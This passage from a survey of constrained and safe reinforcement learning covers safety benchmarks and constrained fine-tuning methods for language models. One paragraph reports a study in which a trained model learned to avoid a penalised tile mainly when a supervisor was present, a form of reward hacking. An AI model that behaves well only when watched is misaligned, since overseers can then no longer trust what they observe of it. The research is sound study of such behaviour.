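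Constrained training helps explain this pattern. The best policy under a limit usually uses the whole allowance, so any change that raises the constrained quantity breaks the limit. If collisions on the fast route in the delivery robot's first town rise from 0.2 to 0.25 per trip, the robot's overall collision rate rises from 0.05 to 0.06, while its reward stays at 6.84. A designer can leave a margin by training with a stricter limit. Taking the fast route on 17% of trips instead of 21% would have kept the robot within the original limit after this change, but reduced its reward by 0.17 points per trip.

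A margin helps only if the agent's predictions are roughly right. The assumption most likely to fail first is that the source data cover what the agent meets in the target. That assumption failed for the robot that had never seen a pole and for the agent whose forbidden area became its only way through. Changed dynamics are just as common, but action noise and simulator disagreement offer some protection against them. Gaps in the data are harder to fix because safe training creates them. Srinivasan and colleagues leave to future work how a safety critic should treat unfamiliar states.

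Most of these experiments also keep the definition of harm fixed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a guide may be useless if the cost function changes. The CRAX benchmark, which Tomilin and colleagues also use to study safety transfer, has a task suited to testing such changes. A spider-like robot has to keep certain legs off the ground, and each difficulty level adds another leg, so a gait that is safe at one level can be unsafe at the next.

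## Benchmark environments and what they show

Many of the experiments described so far used a few simulated benchmarks, which are shared sets of tasks for comparing methods. A good benchmark for constrained or multi-objective agents reports cost separately from reward, so that researchers don't mistake a reckless agent for a skilled one. Safety must also conflict with the task, because an agent that ignores cost will pass if the most rewarding behaviour is already safe. The benchmark must let researchers change the cost limit and the difficulty, and test agents in environments unlike those used in training. It must also record violations during training, since two agents with the same final cost may have had very different numbers of accidents while learning.

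### AI Safety Gridworlds and the hidden score

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) released one of the earliest suites, *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small grid worlds in which an agent usually gains 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step. Researchers judge the agent by a performance score that it never sees. In some tasks this score equals the reward, but in others it also counts harm that the reward leaves out, as in Sokoban, the box-pushing task used to test low-impact agents. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports that the short path in Sokoban, which traps the box in a corner, earns a reward of 45 but a hidden score of 35, while the longer, harmless path scores 43 on both.

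The hidden score suits research on incomplete rewards, but it is a poor test of constrained methods. In most of these tasks the agent receives no cost signal, so a Lagrangian method would have nothing to limit. The score also adds safety and task performance into one number. An agent that stands still for all 100 steps of an episode harms nothing but scores −100, far below an agent that traps the box.

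One task comes closer to a constrained problem. A robot that is not waterproof has to cross an island, always knows its distance from the water, and should stay dry even while learning. Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on this task. Both learned to reach the goal, but only after entering the water more than 100 times, because neither can use the distance as a constraint. In another task, a bridge over lava moves by one cell between training and testing. The two algorithms' average returns in the test were −78.5 and −72.5, and some agents ran straight at the lava.

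Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models text versions of the grid worlds, then trained small models on the visible reward. In one task, a supervisor is present in half of all episodes, and the short path crosses a tile where the agent loses 30 points if the supervisor is there. The hidden score deducts the 30 points for crossing the tile whether or not the supervisor is present. After training, a model with 14 billion parameters had a visible reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25.

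An agent that crossed the tile in every episode would lose an average of 15 points of visible reward, so its visible reward could not exceed 35. The model must therefore have avoided the tile in most supervised episodes and crossed it in nearly all the others. GPT-5-mini, without any training on the task, scored 28 and 13, which fits an agent that crosses the tile with or without supervision. Training on the visible reward thus produced a model that avoided the tile mainly under supervision, though this run stopped before it had fully converged.

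A model can also get a good hidden score by accident. In a task about accepting shutdown, Qwen3-235B-Thinking's hidden score was close to the maximum, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the shutdown tile for an item to collect.

### Safety Gym and its successors

Safety Gym meets more of the criteria. It reports reward and cost separately and lets researchers set any cost limit. Ray and colleagues proposed measuring the average cost per step over all of training as well as the final cost. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) extended it in *Safety-Gymnasium*, which adds more robots and tasks, including tasks with teams of agents or camera images. It is now the most widely used benchmark for safe control of simulated robots.

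*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) objects that the earlier benchmark's vision tasks are still two-dimensional navigation problems, since nothing moves vertically, and that the hazards either stay still or follow fixed tracks. Its suite uses the engine of the video game Doom. The agent sees only a first-person image and must perform one of six tasks, such as climbing down a cave without falling or collecting health items without touching poison. Each task has three levels of difficulty, an adjustable limit and a variant in which any violation has immediate consequences.

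Six methods were trained for 500 million steps, with five runs each. PPO with PID control met the limits most reliably and most often had the best reward. PPO-Lagrangian stayed close to the limits but often earned little reward. A fixed penalty gave erratic results. In the health-item task, the agent with this penalty earned a reward of 28.2 at the first level but only 0.01 at the second, where it had effectively stopped collecting items.

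Rewards are low at the hardest levels partly because it is hard to explore under a cost limit. With PID control, an agent that spent 300 million steps on the hardest level of the health-item task became too cautious to learn the task, earning a reward of 6.65 with a cost of 3.89. An agent that divided the same number of steps equally among the three levels earned 18.82 with a cost of 4.90.

*SafeOR-Gym* (2025) takes its tasks from operations research, the field where constrained decision processes began. They include production planning, power systems and the scheduling of chemical plants. The benchmark reports explicit costs, and its constraints are more realistic than those of the earlier OR-Gym, which consists mainly of toy problems such as packing a knapsack. Constraints like these often have a clear meaning, such as the capacity of a machine.

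### CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues released the CRAX benchmark suite in June 2026. It runs both simulation and training on a graphics processor, and its peak speed on three shared tasks was 25 to 180 times that of Safety-Gymnasium. The full evaluation took two weeks on one processor, and the team estimates it would have taken close to a year with Safety-Gymnasium. The table describes the eight tasks.

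| Task | What the robot has to do | What incurs cost | How levels 1, 2 and 3 differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reach a series of goals | Hazards | 12, 16 and 20 hazards |
| Circle | Circle a fixed point | Leaving the arena, hazards | Smaller arena; 0, 1 and 2 hazards |
| Push | Push a block to a goal | Hazards | Goal is still, slow or faster |
| Reach | Touch a target with a jointed arm | Arm over a hazard | 4, 7 and 10 hazards |
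| Pathway | Walk forward on two legs | Feet in hazards, falling | Gaps of up to 6, 4 and 2 metres |
| Height | Move a humanoid forward | Rising above a set height | 1.30, 1.15 and 1.00 metres |
| Lift | Walk on six legs | Certain feet touching the floor | 2, 3 and 4 restricted feet |
| Velocity | Run as a humanoid | Exceeding a speed limit | 1.41, 1.06 and 0.71 metres per second |

They trained ordinary PPO and seven safety methods on every task and level for 500 million steps. Each method had ten seeds (independent runs with different random numbers). A method counts as safe on a task if its average cost per episode is below 25, and it wins the task if it earns the most reward of the safe methods. The table gives the results over all 24 combinations of task and level. The last two columns apply the same rules to the reported averages, but with a cost cut-off of 27.

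| Method | Safe below 25 | Wins | Safe below 27 | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 96% | 2 | 100% | 1 |
| FOCOPS | 83% | 6 | 96% | 6 |
| PPO with PID control | 79% | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| P3O | 71% | 8 | 88% | 7 |
| CRPO | 58% | 3 | 88% | 5 |
| Fixed penalty | 50% | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| Sauté RL | 25% | 1 | 25% | 1 |
| PPO without safety | 12% | 2 | 12% | 2 |

### What the scoring rewards

A method that trains to a cost limit of 25 should end up with a cost close to 25, so small errors decide whether it counts as safe. All five failures of PID control had costs between 25.2 and 26.5, but they count the same as PPO's cost of 1,245 on the second level of Velocity. On the first level of Goal, FOCOPS earned 37.2 at a cost of 25.1 and ranked below PPO-Lagrangian, which earned 34.3 at a cost of 24.9. With a cut-off of 27, the share of results that count as safe rises from 79% to 100% for PID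 control and from 58% to 88% for CRPO. The fixed penalty and Sauté RL do not improve, because their failures exceeded the limit by a wide margin.

The safety percentage therefore favours methods that keep cost well below the limit. On the second level of Goal, PPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 7.3 and a reward of 16.7, while FOCOPS had a cost of 24.6 and a reward of 73.3. Both count as safe, but a firm that accepted a cost of 25 would much prefer the FOCOPS agent.

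Counting wins has a different flaw, since it ignores how much better the winner was. One of P3O's eight wins is on the hardest level of Lift, where no safe agent had learned to walk. P3O earned 0.1 there, and the other safe methods earned 0.0. The hardest level of Push also counts as one win for FOCOPS, which earned 40.8 there, while the next best safe method earned 5.9.

Both of PPO's wins come from tasks where the limit does not bind. On the first level of Height, PPO earned 5,230 at a cost of 20.2 while ignoring safety, but PPO-Lagrangian earned only 2,793. This gap is odd because a multiplier that starts at zero should stay there if the agent never exceeds the limit, so PPO-Lagrangian should behave like ordinary PPO. The gap could be chance, or it could come from how CRAX updates the multiplier, which is by comparing the cost per step with the limit divided by the episode's length. An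 episode that ends early can have a high cost per step but a low total, which could raise the multiplier even when the agent is within the limit.

The fixed penalty's poor result is also weaker evidence against fixed penalties than it appears. Tomilin and colleagues used a weight of 1 on every task without tuning it, although they tuned or varied the settings of other methods. A weight chosen for each task would probably have done better. Their result confirms that one weight does not suit many tasks, but it does not show how a well-tuned penalty compares with a learned one.

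### Costs during training and under other limits

CRAX also measures how far each method exceeds the cost limit during training, as the average excess cost divided by the limit. If the limit is 25, an agent with a cost of 50 for the first half of training and 20 for the second half would score 0.5, because it exceeded the limit by 100% for half the time.

P3O had eight wins, but it looks worse by this measure. Of the four methods compared on the first level, it learned fastest on average but had the largest violations on every task except Circle. On Velocity, its average excess over the limit was larger than the limit itself. PID control had smaller violations than PPO-Lagrangian wherever either exceeded the limit, as expected from the theory of damping. P3O's violations may not matter for a robot that learns in a simulator, but they could rule out the method for one that learns among people.

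When Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35, it adapted to each one. Reward fell more when the limit was lowered from 25 to 15 than it rose when the limit was raised from 25 to 35. This fits the theoretical prediction that the best return is a concave function of the limit.

### Seeds and settings

A comparison based on few runs per method can be mostly noise. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method with 20 seeds on the first level of each task and calculated how the uncertainty shrinks as seeds are added. The 95% confidence interval extended about 90% of the mean in each direction with two seeds, 40% with three, and 22% with five. Adding more seeds narrowed it little on most tasks, and the hardest tasks still had intervals of about 30% with 20 seeds because some runs never learned anything useful.

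A narrow interval can be misleading too. On Reach and Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results. Many comparisons in this field, including the tests of SafeQIL on human demonstrations, use three runs. Differences of 20% or 30% between methods in such tests deserve little weight.

Leike and colleagues trained each agent 20 times and discarded the worst quarter of the runs because A2C was unstable. Discarding them shows more clearly what an algorithm can learn, but a safety study should keep the worst runs, since a designer who trains only once might get one of them.

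The underlying algorithm's settings can matter more than the safety method. FOCOPS performed best on Push at all three levels in the main comparison. Tomilin and colleagues then lowered PPO's clip setting, which limits policy updates, from 0.3 to 0.1 on the first level. The table gives the rewards after 300 million steps, averaged over three seeds.

| Method | Clip 0.3 | Clip 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 | 81.2 |
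| PPO with PID control | 31.4 | 81.4 |
| P3O | 34.0 | 82.1 |
| FOCOPS, which has no clip setting | 50.3 | 50.3 |

The three methods that had trailed FOCOPS now earned over 60% more reward than it did, with costs between 24.9 and 25.9. Changing FOCOPS's own limit on policy updates also raised its reward, to 71.2 in a longer run, but this was still below the other three. The default clip setting came from a library tuned for unconstrained locomotion, so FOCOPS's wins on Push may be weak evidence about how it handles cost.

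Costs were much less sensitive to the general settings. With PPO-Lagrangian, PID control and FOCOPS, they stayed within about 1.5 of the limit on Goal and Push under all but one of the settings tested. Sauté RL was the exception among the safety methods. Depending on the discount factor for its budget, it either behaved as if there were no limit or met the limit with almost no reward, which makes its 25% safety rate hard to interpret.

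HASARD and CRAX have the same lead author and include most of the same methods, yet PID control did best on HASARD and ranked first in only one of 24 cases on CRAX. A designer should therefore use published rankings to shortlist methods, then test several on the actual task, tuning each with equal effort.

### Learning from images

Most CRAX results come from agents that receive exact measurements of their own joints and of nearby objects. Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO, PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and FOCOPS on 64-by-64-pixel camera images. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned a meaningful policy, including PPO, which was trained without a safety limit.

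On Goal, Push and Circle, every method earned less reward with a camera on the robot than with exact measurements, and less still with a camera that viewed the scene from outside. With the outside camera, no agent learned to push the block. The constrained agents also had more trouble staying within the cost limit. Poor vision harms the cost critic as well as the policy, because an agent cannot predict the cost of a hazard it cannot locate.

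HASARD's agents learn from images, but their controls are simplified, with no joints to coordinate. Vision was still a large part of the difficulty. Colouring each object by type raised the reward by 21% in one task, and giving agents the distance to what each pixel showed raised it by 34% in another.

### Multi-objective agents in varied environments

*On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew, 2025) introduced MORL-Generalization, which tests whether agents with several objectives can cope with changes in their environment. Its lunar landing task varies gravity, wind and engine power, and its walking tasks vary friction and body masses. The other tasks are a maze with lava and the stages of Super Mario Bros.

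The benchmark has to score a whole set of policies rather than a single one. It first rescales each objective so that the optimal policies for an environment range from 0 to 1. It then measures the area of all points that at least one of the agent's policies equals or beats on every objective. (With three or more objectives, the area becomes a volume.) The final score is

(area covered by the agent's policies) / (area covered by the optimal policies)

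Suppose the optimal policies score (1, 0), (0.8, 0.8) and (0, 1) on task performance and safety. Together they cover an area of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. An agent whose only policy scores (0.8, 0.4) covers 0.32, so its final score is 0.32 / 0.64 = 0.5. An agent whose only policy scores (0.4, 0.8) also gets 0.5, although its safety score is twice as high. The measure therefore shows how good a range of trade-offs an agent offers, but not whether any of them is safe enough.

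Teoh and colleagues tested eight multi-objective algorithms with five seeds each and changed the environment after every training episode. The best algorithm scored 0.66 on lunar landing, 0.56 on a one-legged hopper, 0.41 on a humanoid, 0.37 on the lava maze, 0.28 on a running robot and 0.07 on Super Mario Bros. Scores were close to zero on a Mario stage left out of training, even though it looked like a combination of training stages. In one lava maze, an agent trained on many mazes wandered at random until it found the goals, while an agent trained on that maze alone took efficient routes.

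Another test bears on whether a single reward is enough. The hopper's usual reward combines forward speed, control effort and a bonus for not falling. In new environments, several multi-objective agents earned more of this combined reward than an ordinary agent trained directly on it. On a normal floor, the best policy of one such agent had a weight of 0.84 on speed. On a slippery floor, its best policy had weights of 0.52 on speed and 0.40 on torso height, which kept the robot upright.

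The comparison favours the multi-objective agents because Teoh and colleagues sampled many trade-offs in each test environment and kept the best result. They gave the ordinary agent as many attempts, but all with the same policy. In practice, someone would have to choose the right trade-off for each new environment, and testing the options on a real slippery floor would cause falls. The result does show that a set of policies can contain one that works in conditions where a single policy fails.

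MORL-Generalization has no cost limits, and CRAX has only one task reward. In *Safe and Balanced*, Gu, Sel and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark with both several rewards and limits on expected cost, and used it to test an extension of CRPO. Such tasks are closer to the delivery firm's problem of balancing speed and battery use under a collision limit.

### Harms missing from the benchmarks

The table compares the main suites by the criteria at the start of this section.

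| Suite | Separate cost | Conflict with the task | Adjustable limit | Graded difficulty | Changed test environments | Violations during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Gridworlds | One task | Yes | No | No | One task | One task |
| Safety-Gymnasium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| HASARD | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Training curves |
| MORL-Generalization | As objectives | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
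| CRAX | Yes | Most tasks | Yes | Yes | Transfer tests | Yes |

CRAX meets the most criteria, but several kinds of harm, including irreversible damage, are largely absent from all of these suites. In most navigation tasks, a robot that enters a hazard incurs some cost and drives out again with nothing broken. Under a cost limit of 25, it can do this in every episode. The box in the corner is a rare example of lasting damage, but the grid world gives the agent no cost for it.

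Safety-Gymnasium, HASARD and CRAX also do not test what happens when the cost function is incomplete. They judge an agent by the same cost it received in training, so harm that the cost omits does not affect its score. In CRAX's Push task, for example, only the robot's own contact with hazards incurs cost, and the block passes through them freely. If the hazards were people, a robot could push the block through a crowd and still count as safe, like the delivery robot whose trailer had no sensor. A benchmark could test for this by scoring the agent on a second, more complete cost that is hidden from it. This would combine the grid worlds' hidden score with the separate costs of the later suites.

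The suites also contain few people or other agents who react to the agent's actions. HASARD has bystanders who roam, and the moving goal in CRAX keeps a fixed speed. Real pedestrians step aside, stop or misjudge what a robot will do. A robot trained among obstacles that never react may learn to be too timid, or may rely on gaps that close when people notice it. One of the grid worlds includes a friend and an opponent who predict the agent's choices, but they only decide which of two boxes holds a reward.

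Rare catastrophes are the hardest to test for. CRAX averages final costs over 128 test episodes, or 1,280 if each of the ten runs has its own. A disaster that happens once in 10,000 episodes would probably not occur in either sample, and if it did, the average could hide it. Leike and colleagues note that a test suite can reveal a problem but cannot prove that there is none, and they recommend formal verification as a complement. Researchers could also start test episodes in states just short of an accident, which would show how well an agent recovers from danger but not how often it gets into danger.

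## Language models and other large pretrained models

A language model can do harm through what it writes, for example by explaining how to launder money. Developers first train the model to predict text and then fine-tune it, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action, so each episode lasts one step. Developers also subtract β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model from the reward, which discourages the language model from producing strange text that the reward model overrates.

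Standard RLHF trains a single reward model for both helpfulness and safety. These goals conflict when a user asks for help with something dangerous, so the person comparing the answers has to decide which matters more.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, so labellers did not have to weigh one against the other. Crowdworkers first marked each answer as safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then ranked answers to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness. Labellers agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference. *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset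 with the same kind of labels, also supports treating the two separately, since its helpfulness scores did not correlate significantly with whether an answer was safe.

A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model learns from the harm rankings and safety labels, so that harmful answers get a positive cost and safe ones a negative cost. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) explains that this turns fine-tuning into a constrained decision process, which Dai and colleagues solve with PPO-Lagrangian.

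Researchers applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model from 2023. Before the second and third rounds, they attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers and added those prompts to the training set. The share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human comparisons, the final model gained 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness on the Elo scale used in chess, which means it would win about 89% of comparisons with the original on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

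Almost any safety training would have improved a model that answered harmfully half the time, so the comparison with fixed penalties is more informative. Dai and colleagues trained on R − νC, where R is the reward and C the cost, with seven weights ν from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one objective at the expense of the other, and even weights of 1 and 2 did worse than Safe RLHF, as judged by GPT-4.

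In theory, a fixed weight should do equally well here. The divergence term gives each λ a single best policy, so there are no ties like those in the delivery robot example, and training at the right λ from the start should lead to the same model. The advantage probably comes from how the weight changed during training, or from reaching a good value between the fixed weights tested.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that accept images as well as text. It updates the logarithm of the multiplier:

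ln λ ← ln λ + α λ (average cost above the limit)

This keeps λ positive, but a small λ grows slowly. With α = 0.1 and a constant violation of 1, λ takes about six updates to rise from 1 to 2 and roughly 1,000 to rise from 0.01 to 1. A model that has been safe for a long time could therefore become harmful well before the penalty rises much.

### What an average over prompts hides

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero. They limited the average cost instead because reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee that every possible answer is safe.

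Suppose 90 of every 100 prompts are ordinary questions, which the model answers safely at a cost of −2 each. The other ten are dangerous requests, and the model complies at a cost of 12 each. The average cost is −0.6, so the model meets a limit of zero on average cost even though a tenth of its answers are harmful. The negative costs of the safe answers offset the positive costs of the harmful ones. If the model became more cautious on ordinary questions, its answers to dangerous requests could get worse without exceeding the limit.

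The average cost also depends on the mix of prompts. If dangerous requests rise from 10% to 20% of prompts, the same model has an average cost of 0.8, which exceeds the limit. This dependence on the starting state is a particular problem for language models because an attacker can choose the prompt.

A developer could remove the credits by setting the cost to 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. A limit of 0.01 would mean that at most 1% of answers are harmful, but all of those could be about suicide. A separate limit for each category of harm would prevent that, but each limit would need its own multiplier. Several successors to Safe RLHF address other weaknesses, but most still limit an average.

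### High-confidence limits

A measured average can fall below the limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test that a model must pass after training. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets aside some prompts, scores the model's answers to them and calculates an upper bound on the true average cost:

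sample average + t × (standard deviation) / √m

where m is the number of answers and t depends on the required confidence. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns no model. To make a pass more likely, training uses a stricter constraint with a similar safety margin.

Suppose 4,000 test answers have an average cost of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 8. At 90% confidence, the upper bound on the average cost is about −0.34, so the model meets a limit of zero. This guarantee covers only the average, and if the costs follow a bell curve, nearly half of the answers still have a positive cost.

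Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that it also relies on the cost model and on deployment prompts resembling the test prompts. Their cost model learns only from comparisons, without the safety labels that Dai and colleagues used. Adding the same constant to every cost leaves all the comparisons unchanged, so a limit of zero doesn't necessarily separate what people consider harmful from what they don't.

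In 30 trials with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. If the trials can be treated as independent, this is just enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below the permitted 10%. Chittepu and colleagues also trained one model with HC-RLHF and one with Safe RLHF at each of five limits. The HC-RLHF models met all five, while the Safe RLHF models broke the two strictest. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's for 46 and more harmful for 29.

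### A fixed penalty and a different cost model

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the learned multiplier with a penalty like P3O's, which puts a fixed weight λ on any average cost above the limit. They prove that the best policy for this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least the largest possible reward divided by ε. With rewards between 0 and 10 and a tolerance of 0.01, λ must be at least 1,000. In practice they choose a moderate λ by trying several values, so the designer is again tuning a weight. They state that the limit holds on average, not for each answer, and argue that limiting the worst answer would make training brittle.

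Pandit and colleagues also train the cost model only on labels of safe or unsafe, without rankings. Five answers to one prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels, so the rankings can outweigh the labels. If all five answers are harmless, some must still rank as more harmful than others, and their costs can rise above zero. Pandit and colleagues also found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacted to alarming words. For example, it rated as unsafe an answer telling a novelist that nobody can realistically pick a lock without a lockpick.

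They had both cost models rate 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF model. Their own classified 786 as safe, and human experts agreed on 714 of these. Safe RLHF's cost model classified only 94 as safe, so it rejected more than 600 answers that the experts considered safe.

Dai and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about labels. When they used a safety classifier's scores as the cost, training reduced harm much less than it did with their combined cost model. The two teams used different data and scores, so neither result settles whether rankings help.

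In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, the new method's answer was less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 677 cases and more harmful in 455. It was more helpful in 602 and less helpful in 503. The comparison tests the new penalty and the new cost model together. On 120 unseen jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request as an innocent one, the new method gave 106 safe answers and Safe RLHF gave 22. The jailbreak figures come from the new method's own cost model, so the human comparison is better evidence.

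### Constrained preference optimisation

The divergence term allows a shortcut that avoids reinforcement learning. For a given λ, the best policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( (R(x, y) − λC(x, y)) / β )

where x is the prompt, y the answer and π₀ the original model. It raises the probability of answers with a high combined score and lowers that of the rest. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this relationship in reverse. The logarithm of π/π₀, multiplied by β, equals the combined score plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when training compares two answers, so a developer can fit the language model directly to recorded human choices.

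SafeDPO applies the idea to the Safe RLHF problem. With SACPO, another method of this type, a developer can train a model for helpfulness first and then adjust it for safety. These steps can be separated because the exponential above splits into one factor for reward and one for cost.

These methods need less compute than reinforcement learning, and they seem about as safe. When Pandit and colleagues compared their method with SACPO, people judged its answers less harmful in 554 cases and more harmful in 509. Against a variant called P-SACPO, 948 of 1,172 comparisons on harm were ties. Their method had a clearer advantage in helpfulness, where it beat SACPO by 695 to 461. However, training on recorded answers does not measure how harmful the new model's own answers are, so the developer has to check afterwards that they stay within the limit.

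### Adjustment at answering time

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use the same formula without changing the language model at all. Their method, LARA, has four steps:

1. Sample several answers from the unchanged model to each of a small set of prompts, and score their reward and cost.
2. For a trial value of λ, reweight the answers by exp((R − λC)/β) and calculate their average cost.
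3. Raise λ if the average is above the limit and lower it otherwise, halving the search range each time.
4. In use, generate several answers to each prompt and return the one with the highest R − λC.

The search works because the average cost never rises as λ increases. Suppose the model is equally likely to give a full but harmful answer, with a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, or a refusal, with a reward of 0 and a cost of −1. With β = 1, the formula gives the harmful answer a probability of 88% at λ = 0 and 50% at λ = 1, which brings the average cost to zero. Limiting the average cost to −0.5 requires λ ≈ 1.55, and the model still gives the harmful answer a quarter of the time.

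Returning the best of several answers only approximates this mix. At λ = 1.55 the refusal scores higher, so a system that generated ten answers would almost always refuse. In tests on two models of about 3 billion parameters, the approximation was close enough for the calibrated λ to meet the limit. Smaller values violated the limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily.

The Safe RLHF team's own reward and cost models rated LARA as having the best balance of helpfulness and harm among the methods that leave the model unchanged, but rated Safe RLHF better overall. When GPT-4o-mini rated the same answers, changing λ made little difference. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o-mini treating helpfulness and harmlessness as a single quality, since its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the other raters. That is plausible, but LARA's cost model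 and the cost model that judged it learned from similar labels, so they may share mistakes.

LARA also uses its combined score in methods that steer the model word by word, but the theory no longer guarantees that these stay within the limit. On the Llama model, all of these methods scored lower on helpfulness than the model they were steering, as measured by the Safe RLHF team's models. LARA's practical advantage is that an operator can change the limit by recalculating one number, although generating several answers for each prompt takes more computation.

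### Constrained GRPO

Many developers now fine-tune with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which needs no critic. For each prompt, the model generates a group of answers, and GRPO standardises their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation)

Group relative policy optimization makes an answer more likely if it scores above its group's average. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) adds cost limits to this method. Like Roy and colleagues, it uses costs that are 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, so each limit is a maximum violation rate. A Lagrangian update adjusts the weights, which always sum to 1.

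The obvious approach is to combine reward and cost first, as S = λ_R R − λ_C C, and then standardise S. This distorts the weights. If σ_R, σ_C and σ_S are the standard deviations within the group, the weights on the standardised reward and cost are

λ_R σ_R / σ_S and λ_C σ_C / σ_S

Suppose five of ten answers succeed and one violates the limit. The standard deviation is then 0.5 for reward and 0.3 for cost, so with equal weights, safety counts only 0.6 times as much as the task. Girgis and colleagues instead standardise each signal separately before combining them, which restores the equal weights. The table gives the advantages when both weights are 0.5 and the answer that violates the limit is one of the successes.

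| Answer | Combined first | Standardised first |
|---|---|---|
| Success without a violation (4 answers) | 1.22 | 0.67 |
| Success with a violation (1 answer) | −0.82 | −1.00 |
| Failure without a violation (5 answers) | −0.82 | −0.33 |

Training discourages the violation no more than an honest failure when it combines the signals before standardising them, but three times as strongly when it standardises them first.

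Combining the reward and costs first also makes the weights interdependent, because raising the weight on one cost changes σ_S, which rescales the reward and every other cost. The multiplier may therefore rise without having the intended effect on behaviour.

Standardising first has side effects too, and Girgis and colleagues note that it does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian objective. In a group of ten, a single violation has a standardised cost of 3, while five violations have a standardised cost of 1 each. The penalty per violation is therefore weakest on prompts where violations are most common. If costs measured severity, a lone violation would have a standardised cost of 3 whether its severity was 1 or 100.

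A group without violations gives no safety signal under either approach, because all its costs are equal. At a violation rate of 1%, about 90% of groups of ten have no violations. A group in which every answer is harmful also gives no signal, although those prompts need correction most. The multiplier can still rise, because its update uses the overall violation rate, but this has no effect on these groups because the safety signal it multiplies is zero.

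### Tests in a grid world, in driving and in mathematics

In the grid world, an agent had to reach a goal while keeping the rates of stepping on lava and running low on battery to at most 1% each. When the signals were combined before being standardised, both rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. Standardising first let the rates rise towards their limits and made training more stable. The distortion made safety count too much, the opposite of its effect in the worked example. A likely reason is that the agent received the reward only at the goal, so in many groups the reward varied less than the costs.

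Girgis and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model that plans a car's path from images and text. They set targets of 99% for avoiding at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area and driving in the right direction. The overall score for a scene is zero if the car fails to do any of these. The table gives results in ordinary scenes, except for the last column, which gives the overall score in harder, disturbed scenes.

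| Method | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Progress | Score | Score, disturbed scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.836 | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO on the overall score | 89.7% | 80.0% | 0.944 | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| GRPO, tuned fixed weights | 93.2% | 76.5% | 0.890 | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Constrained GRPO, combined first | 95.5% | 88.7% | 0.868 | 0.743 | 0.436 |
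| Constrained GRPO, standardised first | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.796 | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 98.6% | 89.1% | 0.721 | 0.737 | 0.536 |

The signals in the fixed-weight row are standardised separately, so the constraints account for its difference from Constrained GRPO. Training directly on the overall score made the model worse, probably because one violation erases the reward for everything else. When the signals were combined before standardisation, the weight on staying within the drivable area rose nearly to its maximum, but the model still missed the target.

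Standardising first gave the best score in ordinary scenes but barely reduced collisions. PPO-Lagrangian had an at-fault collision in 1.4% of scenes, compared with 4.3% for Constrained GRPO, and also scored higher in disturbed scenes. Someone who cared mainly about collisions would choose PPO-Lagrangian and accept slower progress and the extra work of training a critic.

The mathematics test was about constraints in general, not safety. Models solving school problems were rewarded for short answers, with limits on wrong answers, bad formatting and answers that were not whole numbers. The table gives the share of correct answers.

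| Model size | Combined first | Standardised first | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 64.0% | 71.2% | 60.4% |
| 3 billion | 75.1% | 80.2% | 64.2% |
| 7 billion | 73.1% | 88.7% | 89.1% |

Standardising first helped at every size. Its advantage over PPO-Lagrangian disappeared in the largest model, although its answers there were about a fifth shorter.

### SafeDojo and robot models

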